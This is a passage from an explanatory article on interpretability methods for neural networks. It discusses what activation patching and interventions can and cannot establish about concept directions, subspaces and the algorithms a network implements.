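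Counterfactual claims are easier to test in a network than in most sciences, because we can rerun the same prompt with a chosen change. But it is hard to confirm that the change altered only one concept. Even evidence at the right level may fit several explanations equally well, a set that Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class.

### Which ambiguities remain

Intervention can identify axes that statistics alone can't. For example, suppose compass headings are evenly spread and the output depends only on how far north the heading points. Patching the north–south coordinate then changes the output, while patching the east–west coordinate doesn't.

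Intervention can also show that u₁ + 0.6u₂, the direction ICA returned in the earlier example, blends two correlated concepts, because adding this direction changes outputs that depend only on the second concept.

| What is undetermined | Does intervention settle it? |
|---|---|
| The axes within a subspace | Only if we patch single directions and later layers treat them differently |
| Whether a direction blends correlated concepts | Yes, if some output depends on each concept separately |
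| The number of dimensions | Not by accuracy alone, though we can look for the smallest subspace that works |
| How far a direction tilts towards parts that later layers ignore | Not by outputs alone |
| Which algorithm the network follows | Not in general |

Patching a whole subspace can't determine its axes, because P is the same whichever axes are chosen. As for the last row, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual approach as "what-then-where", in which researchers first choose an algorithm and then search for it in the network. Sutter and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that several algorithms can match one network.

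Specifying the algorithm doesn't determine which subspace the network uses either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network can be aligned with the same algorithm in more than one way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement between the network and the algorithm under every corresponding intervention doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

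Checking activation statistics as well as outputs can narrow the choice of subspace further. In the toy network, patching along any of infinitely many directions gives perfect accuracy, but only patches along (1, 0, 1)/√2 always produce activations that occur naturally. This check is harder to apply to a language model, because we know its natural activations only from samples.
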